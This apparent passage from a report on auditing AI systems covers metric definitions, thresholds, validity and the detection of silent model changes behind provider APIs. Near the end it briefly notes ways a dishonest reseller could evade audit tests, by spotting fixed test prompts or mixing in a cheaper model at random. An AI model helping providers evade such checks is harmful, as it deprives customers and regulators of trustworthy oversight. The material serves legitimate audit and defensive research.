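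The scanner's own errors can also distort the reported rate. If the assistant leaks nothing but the scanner wrongly flags three clean texts in every thousand, the reported rate is 0.3%. If instead 1% of texts contain a leak and the scanner catches three in ten of them, with no false flags, the reported rate is again 0.3%, although the true rate is twice the threshold. Under the specification, the provider must identify known sources of uncertainty, including those in any AI inside the measuring tool, and should quantify or otherwise document the variability. The example's description of the scanner has no entry for sources of uncertainty or for variability.

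The metric also counts replies and log entries together. If 100 of 2,000 replies contain a leak, the leak rate for replies is 5%. Adding 98,000 clean log entries lowers the combined rate to 0.1%, well within the threshold, so a company could pass simply by keeping more detailed logs.

The reason for choosing 0.5% is also weak. The company's engineers considered zero ideal but impractical because scanners produce false positives, so they recorded a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. This confuses how often the scanner is wrong with how many leaks customers should have to tolerate. Staff could instead check the flagged texts by hand, which at 0.3% of 20,000 texts means reading 60. The company could then set a threshold for confirmed leaks that is much closer to the "no personal data" of its own requirement. Under the current threshold, an assistant that writes 100,000 replies a month could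 leak personal data in nearly 500 of them and still conform.

### The drift example

The other invented company forecasts a large online shop's weekly sales for thousands of products. The risk is data drift. If customers start to behave differently from those in the training data, the forecasts may get worse and lead the shop to order too much or too little. The company checks for drift every day and at each deployment, using the Population Stability Index (PSI) with a threshold of 0.20. In the first week of August 2025, the index reaches 0.27. The report records a "fail", a change in the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and a deadline of 15 August for retraining the model on recent data.

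The PSI comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether today's borrowers resemble those on whom they built a model. It sorts records into groups, called bins, and compares each bin's share of the original data with its share now:

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here q is the bin's original share, p is its current share and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half of the shop's orders used to come from new customers and half from returning ones. If the split becomes 70/30, the index is (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.17, which passes. If it becomes 75/25, the index is 0.101 + 0.173 = 0.27, the value in the report.

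The index is easy to compute but hard to interpret. ETSI cites a common rule that treats values below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and anything higher as major drift. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as significant. These cut-offs are conventions, and *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports criticism that they ignore the sample size and the number of bins. With 20 equal bins and only 100 recent records, chance typically produces an index of about 0.2 when nothing has changed. With 10,000 records it produces about 0.002. The index is infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the two data sets.

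*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that very small bins can also dominate the result. A group that grows from 0.1% to 5% of the records adds 0.19 to the index by itself. The paper proposes replacing the fixed cut-offs with a statistical test, but a test can be too sensitive when there are many records. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, although the PSI is only 0.0001. They suggest, among other measures, taking the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adding these up. For a change from 50/50 to 75/25, this gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which means the two distributions overlap by 75%. A judge or a manager can understand this measure without training in statistics.

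Whichever measure the company uses, a shift in inputs is neither harm nor proof of error. In the retailer's case from the first section, the tool's error rate rose from 6% to 8% when the office share of rejections fell from 80% to 60%. The PSI for that change is 0.196, just under a threshold of 0.20, so it passes. If the office share had instead risen to 95%, the PSI would have been 0.23, which fails, even though the error rate would have fallen to 4.5%. If the provider replaces the model with a worse one while the applicants stay the same, the PSI for the applicants does not change.

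Drift metrics are still useful when outcomes take a long time to learn. A bank may not know for a year whether a borrower will default, and the PSI can give it a reason to investigate sooner. In the forecasting example, however, actual sales are known within a week or so, and the company could measure the forecast errors directly. Recording a failure here also seems odd, because the company's stated requirement is that significant drift "should be detected and addressed", and the report shows the company detecting it and planning a correction.

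### What a metric has to fix

A usable metric must specify its population, unit, time window, denominator, subgroups, measuring method and threshold. If any of these is left unspecified, two honest auditors can get different results from the same files.

Suppose the retailer's tool rejects 13,000 of 20,000 applications in one month, and 1,040 of the rejections are wrong because the applicant met the advertised requirements. Suppose also that recruiters have re-read every application, so there is no sampling error. The retailer has agreed to keep "the rate of wrong rejections" at or below 10%, except in the last row of the table, where it has only agreed to keep the rate "low".

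| Left open | One auditor's reading | Another auditor's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All rejections: 1,040 of 13,000 (8%, pass) | No incomplete forms, of which there were 3,000, all rightly rejected: 1,040 of 10,000 (10.4%, fail) |
| Unit | Applications: 1,040 of 13,000 (8%, pass) | People, some of whom applied more than once: 960 of 8,000 (12%, fail) |
| Time window | The month: 8% (pass) | Each week: 6%, 6%, 6% and 14% (fail in the last week) |
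| Denominator | Rejected applications: 1,040 of 13,000 (8%, pass) | Applications from qualified people: 1,040 of 6,500 (16%, fail) |
| Subgroups | All jobs together: 8% (pass) | Office jobs 4%, warehouse jobs 14% (fail for warehouse jobs) |
| Measuring method | Reviewers accept only the listed qualifications: 1,040 of 13,000 (8%, pass) | Reviewers also accept equivalent experience: 1,430 of 13,000 (11%, fail) |
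| Threshold | "Low" means at most 10% (pass) | "Low" means no higher than January's 6% (fail) |

None of these auditors has made a mistake. A recruiter deciding how far to trust the tool's rejections needs the 8%, while a qualified applicant who wants to know the risk of a wrong rejection needs the 16%. The choice of denominator also affects how the figure changes over time. If 7,000 more people apply without any of the required qualifications and the tool rejects them all, the rate among rejections falls from 8% to 5.2%, while the risk for qualified applicants stays at 16%.

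ETSI requires metrics to be precise, relevant and measurable, and to have a unit. A strict auditor could derive everything in the table from "precise", but the specification does not list the denominator or the subgroups, and its own leak rate shows how easily a company can overlook them. The drift example also leaves something out. Its report attributes the failure to an index above the threshold "for three consecutive days", but the metric's definition does not include that condition. An auditor with only the definition would have declared a failure on the first day.

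For the retailer, a full definition might read as follows. The metric is the percentage of complete applications from qualified people that the tool rejects in a calendar month. Two recruiters who cannot see the tool's decision judge whether each applicant is qualified, using the advertised requirements and a written list of equivalents. The retailer reports the figure for all jobs and separately for office and warehouse jobs, and the tool fails if any of the three figures exceeds 10%. Each clause prevents a dispute that could otherwise arise after a bad result.

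The threshold should also apply to the system that people encounter. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an automated tool for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, classes a threshold that covers only the model as a gap. The retailer's hiring tool might reject too many qualified people because a recruiter has set the pass mark too high, even if its language model assesses applications well.

### Who chooses the metric

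Under the ETSI procedure, the audited company defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and proposes the thresholds, so it sets much of the standard it will be audited against. In the leak example, the company's compliance, engineering and operations departments are the only assessors, and its engineers decided that 0.5% was acceptable.

It makes sense for the company to propose the metrics first, because it knows how the system works, which data exist and which failures its customers complain about. A regulator with a small staff could hardly design metrics for every hiring tool and X-ray reader on the market. As a safeguard, the specification requires the outside auditor in a third-party assessment to verify or formally accept the scope and the metrics, and to remain independent and objective. Because this approval comes before the first results, the company cannot easily pick whichever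 metric looks best.

This safeguard answers only part of the criticism. It does nothing in self-assessment, where the company is its own auditor. Even for an outside auditor, it takes much more work to "verify" the leak threshold than to "formally accept" it. Verifying it would mean asking for the scanner's error rates and for evidence that customers can tolerate 0.5%, while formal acceptance might only take a signature on the file. The specification invites feedback from auditors but has no procedure for one who thinks the threshold should be 0.1%.

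Omissions are harder to catch than lenient thresholds. The specification excludes from the assessment any risk that the company has chosen to accept. If the retailer's provider accepted the risk that its tool misreads foreign qualifications, the file would contain no metric for it, and the provider could truthfully report "conformant" every time. An auditor who only checked the listed metrics would not notice. This is harder still for regulators, because the list of documents for different readers gives them the conformity status, the deviations and the links to legal requirements, but reserves the test protocols and detailed results for assessment bodies and the provider itself. A regulator can still demand more under the AI Act, but it has to know there is something to ask for.

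The safeguard would be stronger if the outside auditor drew up a list of risks before seeing the company's. The company would then have to explain, in a document the regulator can read, why it left out any risk on the auditor's list. The auditor could also write down the highest tolerable error rate before learning the system's actual rate. Neither step conflicts with the ETSI specification, and a regulator could require both before relying on the results.

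### Thresholds from law, standards or comparison

A legislature, rather than the company, could set the threshold in law, as traffic laws do with speed limits. Everyone would know the figure in advance, it would be the same for all competitors, and elected representatives would have decided how much harm is acceptable. But the right figure depends on the use. Wrongly rejecting 10% of qualified people may be tolerable for a seasonal job with many similar vacancies nearby but intolerable for the only medical school in a region. A number in a statute is also slow to change when technology improves.

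*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out that the AI Act does not specify what level of confidence a claim of conformity requires, how long the claim must hold, or what fraction of certified systems may turn out to be unacceptable. New York City's hiring law specifies the metric but sets no minimum value for it.

Harmonised standards could fill the gap, since technical committees can revise them more easily than parliaments revise laws. Digital Policy Alert records that EN 18286, the first one for the AI Act, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. According to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote it, the standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and applies to every sector. A company could follow it carefully and still have no agreed figure for wrong rejections.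 The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission has also requested standards on accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a standard on risk management and the first part of a framework on trustworthiness as still in development.

The later standards may not contain many thresholds either. In 2024, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), advised that standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Their main task would be to set criteria by which a provider can show that its own choices are appropriate. Auditors could then reject a threshold that lacked proper justification, but the provider would still be the one to propose it.

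The retailer could also set the threshold by comparison, requiring the tool to make no more mistakes than the recruiters it replaced. If recruiters wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, a tool that wrongly rejects 16% would pass, even though it would fail a fixed limit of 10%. This standard seems fair but is hard to apply, because few employers have ever measured their recruiters' errors, and both figures must come from the same kind of applications and the same method of review. The reach of a bias also matters, not just the average error rate, because a biased tool affects every application rather than only those handled by one recruiter.

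Comparing a system with its earlier version takes less work and catches deterioration that a fixed limit would miss. Paul and Nandy describe a financial advice chatbot whose operator rebuilt its document library three times in six weeks. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, which a 10% limit would not have flagged. But if each version only has to stay within one percentage point of the one before, a system can go from 6% to 11% in five updates and pass every time. *ComplianceAtlas* therefore counts "better than baseline", with no absolute threshold, as a compliance gap.

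Paul and Nandy combine the two approaches. Their threshold is the higher of a fixed floor and the provider's own claimed performance minus a stated tolerance. Suppose a provider claims that its system resists 96% of attempts to manipulate it, with a tolerance of three percentage points, and the floor is 90%. The threshold is then 93%, and a measured 92% fails. The provider must record the claim, the tolerance and the floor with their sources, so that an assessor can contest each one. One weakness is that a provider can lower its threshold by claiming less. Had it claimed only 94%, the threshold would have been 91% and the same system would have passed. Buyers may prefer products with higher claims, which gives providers a reason not to do this. Paul and Nandy concede that the inputs currently rest on expert judgement.

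The most robust of these options seems to be a fixed floor set by a regulator or a standard, combined with a comparison against an unchanging version of the system. The comparison lets the auditor detect when a good system gets worse. The floor limits how much harm the public has to accept, but someone still has to justify the level at which it is set.

### Whether the number measures what the law protects

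A precise metric with a well-chosen threshold can still measure the wrong thing, which is a problem of validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of an employer who uses a model to predict whether applicants would stay in a job for a year. The model predicts well for past employees. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. But people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers. The model's accuracy supports predictions about who will stay, but it does not show that low scorers lack diligence or justify rejecting them automatically.

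They distinguish three kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether the output measures what its users think it measures, such as diligence. Internal validity, in their broad use of the term, concerns whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied. For example, a degree from a famous university may predict good ratings at work only because managers give its graduates the best assignments. External validity concerns whether the finding holds for the people and conditions in which the system will operate. The employer has data only on people it hired, so it does not know how well the model works for applicants it used to reject.

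Mukundan and colleagues cite an education experiment that shows how misleading a metric can be. Nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with help from the language model GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat interface did better than the control group during practice but worse once they had to work without it. A regulator tracking scores on assisted exercises would have concluded that the students were learning more. A version of the interface with safeguards designed for tutoring largely avoided the harm.

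The retailer's wrong-rejection rate has similar weaknesses. Employment law protects applicants from discrimination, and the advertised requirements may discriminate. If the retailer asks for five years of unbroken employment, the tool can apply the rule without error and still exclude many parents who took time off to raise children. The recruiters' verdicts are not neutral either. If the provider trained the tool on the same recruiters' past decisions, the tool and the recruiters may share a prejudice, and their agreement would look like accuracy. The retailer would need to add a metric for differences between groups and have people outside its recruitment department review some applications.

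Validity is easier to establish for some targets than others. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors have defined the disease, it leaves visible signs, and specialists can check the software's results against their own reading of the same images. "Suitability for a job", which the hiring tool is meant to measure, has no comparable definition. A regulator can therefore ask for more exact evidence about the eye software, and should be slower to accept a single score for the hiring tool.

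As a remedy, they propose that an institution write a "validity case" for each consequential claim it makes with an AI system. The institution would state the claim and the people it covers, explain why the data support the claim's stated meaning, list what could undermine it, and specify which decisions the evidence justifies. It would also name the person who answers challenges and the changes that require a new assessment. An assessor would then reach one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or hold off. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. In the retention example, the assessor would require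 the employer to drop the judgement about diligence and would bar automatic rejection without further evidence.

For continuous auditing, such a document could connect the legal duty to the metric, where the ETSI procedure requires only that a metric be "demonstrably related" to its requirement. An outside auditor could dispute the document before any measurement begins. It would not set the threshold. Mukundan and colleagues argue that no universal accuracy figure establishes validity, and that how strong the evidence must be depends on how severe the errors are, whom they affect and whether they can be reversed.

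An employer might reply that nobody asks human interviewers for a validity case, and that a demanding standard for software will only send applicants back to people who judge them arbitrarily. Mukundan and colleagues accept the premise and want equivalent scrutiny for human procedures, which is consistent but would greatly increase the work. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested the validity case in practice, so we don't know whether two assessors with the same file would reach the same finding.

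## Establishing which system the evidence describes

A metric can be fully defined and have a justified threshold, yet describe a system that is no longer in use. Suppose the provider of the retailer's screening tool rents the tool's language model from another company. For each application, the tool sends that company a request that names a model and receives an answer. If the company starts serving a different model under the same name, the tool changes too, even though neither the retailer nor the provider has modified it.

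### Version drift and product drift

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the company changes how it serves that model, for example by adjusting a safety filter, a default setting or the hardware. In product drift, the company replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name.

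Version drift and product drift both happen in practice. In a case of version drift in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded answers from its Claude models and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). In a case of product drift, Google announced in its changelog on 8 October 2026 that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. According to Facchini, such changes appear on the companies' websites, but customers cannot see them from the models' answers alone.

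More precise names help only partly. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. All nine used dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of the version each general name currently pointed to. The name deepseek-chat, for example, stayed in use while the model behind it went through several versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to trace an answer to the safety evaluation of the model that produced it. A provider that requests a dated version avoids most quiet replacements, but the model's developer can still change the filters, hidden instructions or routing around that version.

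### A fairness audit repeated a year later

To find out how long an audit result lasts, Facchini simulated a venture capital fund. Each prompt told a language model to act as an experienced investor, read a start-up's pitch, decide whether to invest and name an amount in euros. The founder's name signalled gender and one of six origins. The founder's university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini submitted each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times, so one run of a model on one pitch took 5,400 calls.

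The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, a year later, covered six models from five providers. A third round in October 2026 tested six models on six different pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls. By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and Together AI had withdrawn the original DeepSeek model from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its dated name, and its pattern of preferences had changed.

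The table gives the main effects for GPT-4.1 as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
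| Female rather than male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966. The prompts in the two September rounds were identical, character for character, so they cannot explain the difference.

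The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is suggestive but not conclusive. A joint test of nine effects gives a p-value of 0.005, so differences this large would arise about once in 200 times if nothing had changed. But when Facchini tested the effects one at a time, treating the 36 founder names as the units and correcting for the number of tests, none of the changes was significant. The joint test also uses a standard formula that tends to find too many differences with so few names, while the individual tests use a method designed for that problem. In 2025, Facchini's software did not record which model had answered, so the model has to be identified from the code that sent the requests.

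The evidence of change is stronger for Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, or from about €37,000 to €71,000, in five weeks between September and October 2026. This result holds after the correction, and the version label in the model's answers stayed the same. However, Facchini reran each model only once and so cannot tell whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

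The successors of the four original models all favoured elite founders too, but their overall patterns differed from those of the originals. Between Mistral's original model and its successor, the premium for elite founders fell from 24,084 to 19,691 euros. Cohen's d, which measures the gap in standard deviations, rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the successor's amounts varied much less. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that the gap had shrunk or that it had grown, depending on the unit.

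### When a bias moves to another metric

The difference between DeepSeek's two models matters more for regulation. Each model first decided whether to fund a founder, then how much to give. The table shows elite founders' advantage in each decision.

| Advantage of elite founders | Original, September 2025 | Successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of founders funded | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
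| Average amount among funded founders | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Average amount, counting refusals as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

The successor funded about 91% of founders with elite degrees and 57% of the others, but among those it funded, the two groups got fairly similar amounts. An audit that reported only the amount among funded founders would show that the gap had shrunk by more than two thirds, even though founders without elite degrees were much more likely to get nothing. An audit of the funding decision alone would detect this new problem, but would have missed most of the original system's bias, which was in the amounts.

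Comparing only funded founders is misleading because the model's decision determines who is in the comparison. Similarly, if the retailer's tool rejected all but the strongest women and then gave the remaining women and men similar scores, an audit of those scores would find no difference. The third measure avoids this problem by including everyone, but it does not show whether a gap comes from refusals or from smaller amounts. An auditor of a system that makes two decisions therefore needs a metric for each decision and one for the combined outcome.

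Facchini measured the two DeepSeek models a year apart, so some of the difference may come from changes in how the models were served. The cause would hardly matter to an investor who switched from one to the other.

### Whether the evidence expires

Facchini explains these results with a theory of evidence anchoring. How long an audit result stays useful depends on where the audited property resides and who controls changes to the model. A flaw peculiar to one model disappears with that model, while a bias that many models learned from similar data should reappear in their successors. A company that runs its own copy of a model decides when it changes, but a company that rents one does not. For a rented model with a bias common to its class, the theory makes four predictions:

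- The bias persists when the model changes.
- Evidence about any one model expires.
- Neither the deployer nor the regulator can see in the evidence, or in the model's answers, when it expires.
- The deployer has to answer for a model it does not control, using evidence about a model that may be gone.

The persistence of the elite premium has the best support. The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, which covered ten models. Across six models and six pitches, it was positive in 35 of 36 combinations and statistically supported in 33. But not every bias persists: the premium for French names disappeared within a year in GPT-4.1. A regulator cannot use the theory to predict which biases a whole class of models shares, and can only find out by testing many models.

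Whether the evidence expired depends on what it was meant to prove. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.20 for the elite premium, GPT-4.1 would have exceeded it in all three rounds, and the 2025 finding would still have been correct in 2026. With a limit of 0.40, the model would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026. Evidence can thus still support a broad conclusion after the exact number has changed. Facchini's definition, under which a result is valid only while it describes what the model name returns, does not distinguish a trivial change from one that crosses a threshold.

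Facchini tested the third prediction by reading the companies' policies and contracts. No contract guaranteed a stable model or a period of notice. The companies stated notice periods in documentation that they can edit, and all of these periods were shorter than a year.

| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
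| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for its original model |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for its original model |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement of the tested model so far |
| Together AI, host of the DeepSeek models | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirections | A removal date only |

In both cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice period with the actual one, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. These documents show that a customer can usually learn the date of a retirement or redirection by watching the right web page, but the documents rarely give dates for version drift. OpenAI, for instance, states only that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can affect outputs.

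The theory needs more testing. Facchini developed it after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds show only that it fits the results. The study covers only one simulated task and one combination, a class-wide bias and a rented model. One person coded the documents with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better contracts. Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair, since an elite degree is not a protected characteristic and might predict success.

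One remedy Facchini proposes is to audit a whole class of models instead of a single one. A fund would then know that any model it rents will probably favour elite founders, but not whether a given model meets a numerical threshold, because the premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the 16 runs. The other remedy is to make providers announce changes, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model in every answer. This seems more useful for regulators who rely on thresholds.

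### Detecting a silent change from outside

Until providers have such duties, outsiders have to infer changes to a model from its answers. An early and widely cited study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they did mathematics, wrote code and handled sensitive questions. OpenAI had openly labelled these versions as different, so the study did not show that a model had changed under a fixed name, a question that later methods address.

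The simplest method is to keep a fixed set of requests and repeat them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift between two versions as the share of requests that lead to a different outcome:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request from the set, and g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes the old and new versions choose, such as "pass" or "reject". If the retailer resubmits 500 stored applications after an update and 30 decisions change, D is 6%. If 15 of those applicants moved from pass to reject and 15 moved the other way, the overall rejection rate would stay the same, and only a comparison of individual decisions would reveal the change. The retailer should also run the old version twice, because language models can answer the same request differently. If 20 decisions differ between those two runs, most of the 6% is variation between runs.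 D also does not count changes in the content of an answer when the outcome stays the same.

A deployer that controls its own updates can run such checks before each update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes gates that block a new version until it meets set safety and performance standards. These gates work only while the old version remains available, so dated version names and notice periods matter.

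Model equality testing compares whole answers instead of decisions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one sample of answers from a trusted reference and another from the service under test, using the same prompts. For each prompt, they count how many positions in two answers contain the same piece of text. They then compute:

distance = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the test sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

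Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, while answers from different sources agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas two samples from the same model would give a distance near zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the distance is at least 6.

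With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%. This was across several alterations, which involved either compressing the model to save computing costs or adding a hidden statistical mark to its text. The test was much weaker at detecting a mild form of compression. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. They found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published models. Chance cannot explain this result, because they used a stricter false alarm rate of 1%, at which fewer than one of 31 faithful services should fail.

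Continuous monitoring needs an even cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The method tracks the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services return and which even a small change to a model tends to shift. On a benchmark of deliberately altered models, it had a 0.915 probability of rating a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.5 for guessing. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

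Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. Almost all affected openly published models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method's main drawback is that only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs.

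Chauvin and colleagues later developed a method that doesn't need the probabilities. They look for inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that the model returns each about half the time. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. In the simplest form of the test, the tester concludes that the model has changed when a token from one sample is missing from the other. Suppose the tester has seen both tokens in a large reference sample and now draws three new answers. If the model hasn't changed, all three will be the same token in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of cases, producing a false alarm. With ten new answers, the false alarm rate falls to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.2%.

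A 23-day trial on 53 services used only three answers per input each day. To limit false alarms, the trial averaged over up to five inputs and required a shift to last at least four days. It found eight changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test repeatedly requests simple choices, such as a number or a colour, and compares the pattern of answers with that of the official service. With 250 requests costing at most about five cents, it detected most substitutions among 16 models. But it could also reject the correct model if the hidden instructions or settings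 had been changed. *KBF* (2026) cites a study in which ten of 34 pairs of services offering the same model differed more than services offering different models did.

For this reason, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence that a service is worse from evidence that it runs a different model. The study tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. That gap proves that customers were getting a worse service, but not that they were getting another model. The paper reports evidence of substitution only when the answers match the fingerprint of a specific other model. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint check. If the retailer's provider buys access through a reseller, the model's identity is in doubt even before any drift.

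A dishonest company can also try to recognise the test. *KBF* warns that a reseller could identify a fixed set of questions and forward only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a company that uses a cheaper model for a random share of requests, which dilutes the evidence. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test meant to be harder to spot, but its designers have not tried it against an opponent who knows the method. The test also requires a local copy of the genuine model, which rules out closed models. Contracts may also limit testing, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside testing.

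For a closed model, the only available reference is usually an earlier sample from the same service. An auditor should therefore collect one on the day of the audit, because nobody can collect it after the model has changed. If a later test detects a difference from that sample, the auditor should measure the error rate again rather than assume it has changed. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance separating two sets of outputs and the difference in accuracy on a coding task, so the size of a shift in wording does not reliably show how much the error rate has changed.

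### What an identity record should contain

An identity record is the part of the evidence record that specifies what the auditor tested. Facchini's study shows its value. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts because the prompt files survived along with their hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents of each file. If anyone alters a file, its hash changes. No similar record existed for the model that answered in 2025. A record for the retailer's tool might contain the following.

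| Part | What to record | What remains uncertain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name requested, the version reported in the answer, the host, and the date and time | Whether two results concern the same model |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, length limits and the tool's pass mark | Whether someone changed the tool without changing the model |
| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions, with a hash | Whether new instructions caused a new result |
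| Tools | Each program the model can use, with its version and permissions | Whether an outside program caused an error |
| Retrieval data | A dated copy or hash of the documents the system can search | Whether the model or its documents went out of date |
| Filters | The version of each filter on inputs and outputs | Whether a refusal came from the model or a filter |
| Measuring method | The test cases, scoring rules and software version | Whether the system changed or only the measurement |
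| Reference answers | Repeated answers to a fixed set of test prompts | Whether the model changed while every label stayed the same |

No single party can fill in the whole table. The retailer knows its pass mark, and the tool's provider knows the system prompt, but only the company that serves the language model knows its filters and routing. A record should mark any entry its author cannot fill in as unknown and name the company that could supply it, because a blank might suggest that there was no filter.

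The last row is necessary because a version label can be accurate without showing every change, as when claude-fable-5-1 changed its behaviour under the same label. Setting a model's randomness to zero does not solve this problem because, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, it reduces variation in the answers but does not keep the same version in service.

Systems that act in many steps, using tools and memory, need longer records, because what they have stored from earlier work can also affect their behaviour. There is little research to draw on so far. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) classified 262 papers on validating such systems and found only 14 that mainly concerned whether results stay valid over time.

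### When a changed system counts as new in law

A record can show that a system has changed, but which changes matter is a legal question. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after market launch that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

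In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) proposes a criterion for whether an AI system remains the same over time. A system's identity depends on its function, the standards it has to meet, such as accuracy and fairness, and how well it meets them. It remains the same system if none of the three changes. One example is a hospital tool that prioritizes emergency patients. After a disease outbreak among older patients, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but doctors find the explanations have become useless. By Ferrario's criterion, it is probably a different system unless the provider had planned for these changes.

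The example shows why accuracy alone cannot establish whether a tool is still the same system. Taken literally, though, Ferrario's criterion is too strict for systems that change often, since their performance is never exactly the same in any two months, so it needs a tolerance for each metric. The retailer's provider could state, for example, that the tool remains the same system as long as its purpose is unchanged and it rejects at most 10% of qualified applicants in each group the provider reports on.

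Such a statement would also make the legal test easier to apply, because the provider could check whether a change had pushed the tool past a stated limit. But the Act puts the duty on the hiring tool's provider, while the company behind the language model may cause the change without telling anyone.

The exemption for planned changes can help or weaken the test, depending on how precise the plan is. A provider might plan to replace its language model with any successor that stays within the stated limits on a fixed set of applications. It could then make regular updates without a new assessment each time, much as under the American change control plans for medical devices. A plan that merely refers to "improvements to the underlying model" would cover almost anything, including a successor like DeepSeek's, in which the bias moved from the amounts to the funding decision. Assessors should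 accept a planned change only if the plan includes the metrics and limits that the change must meet.

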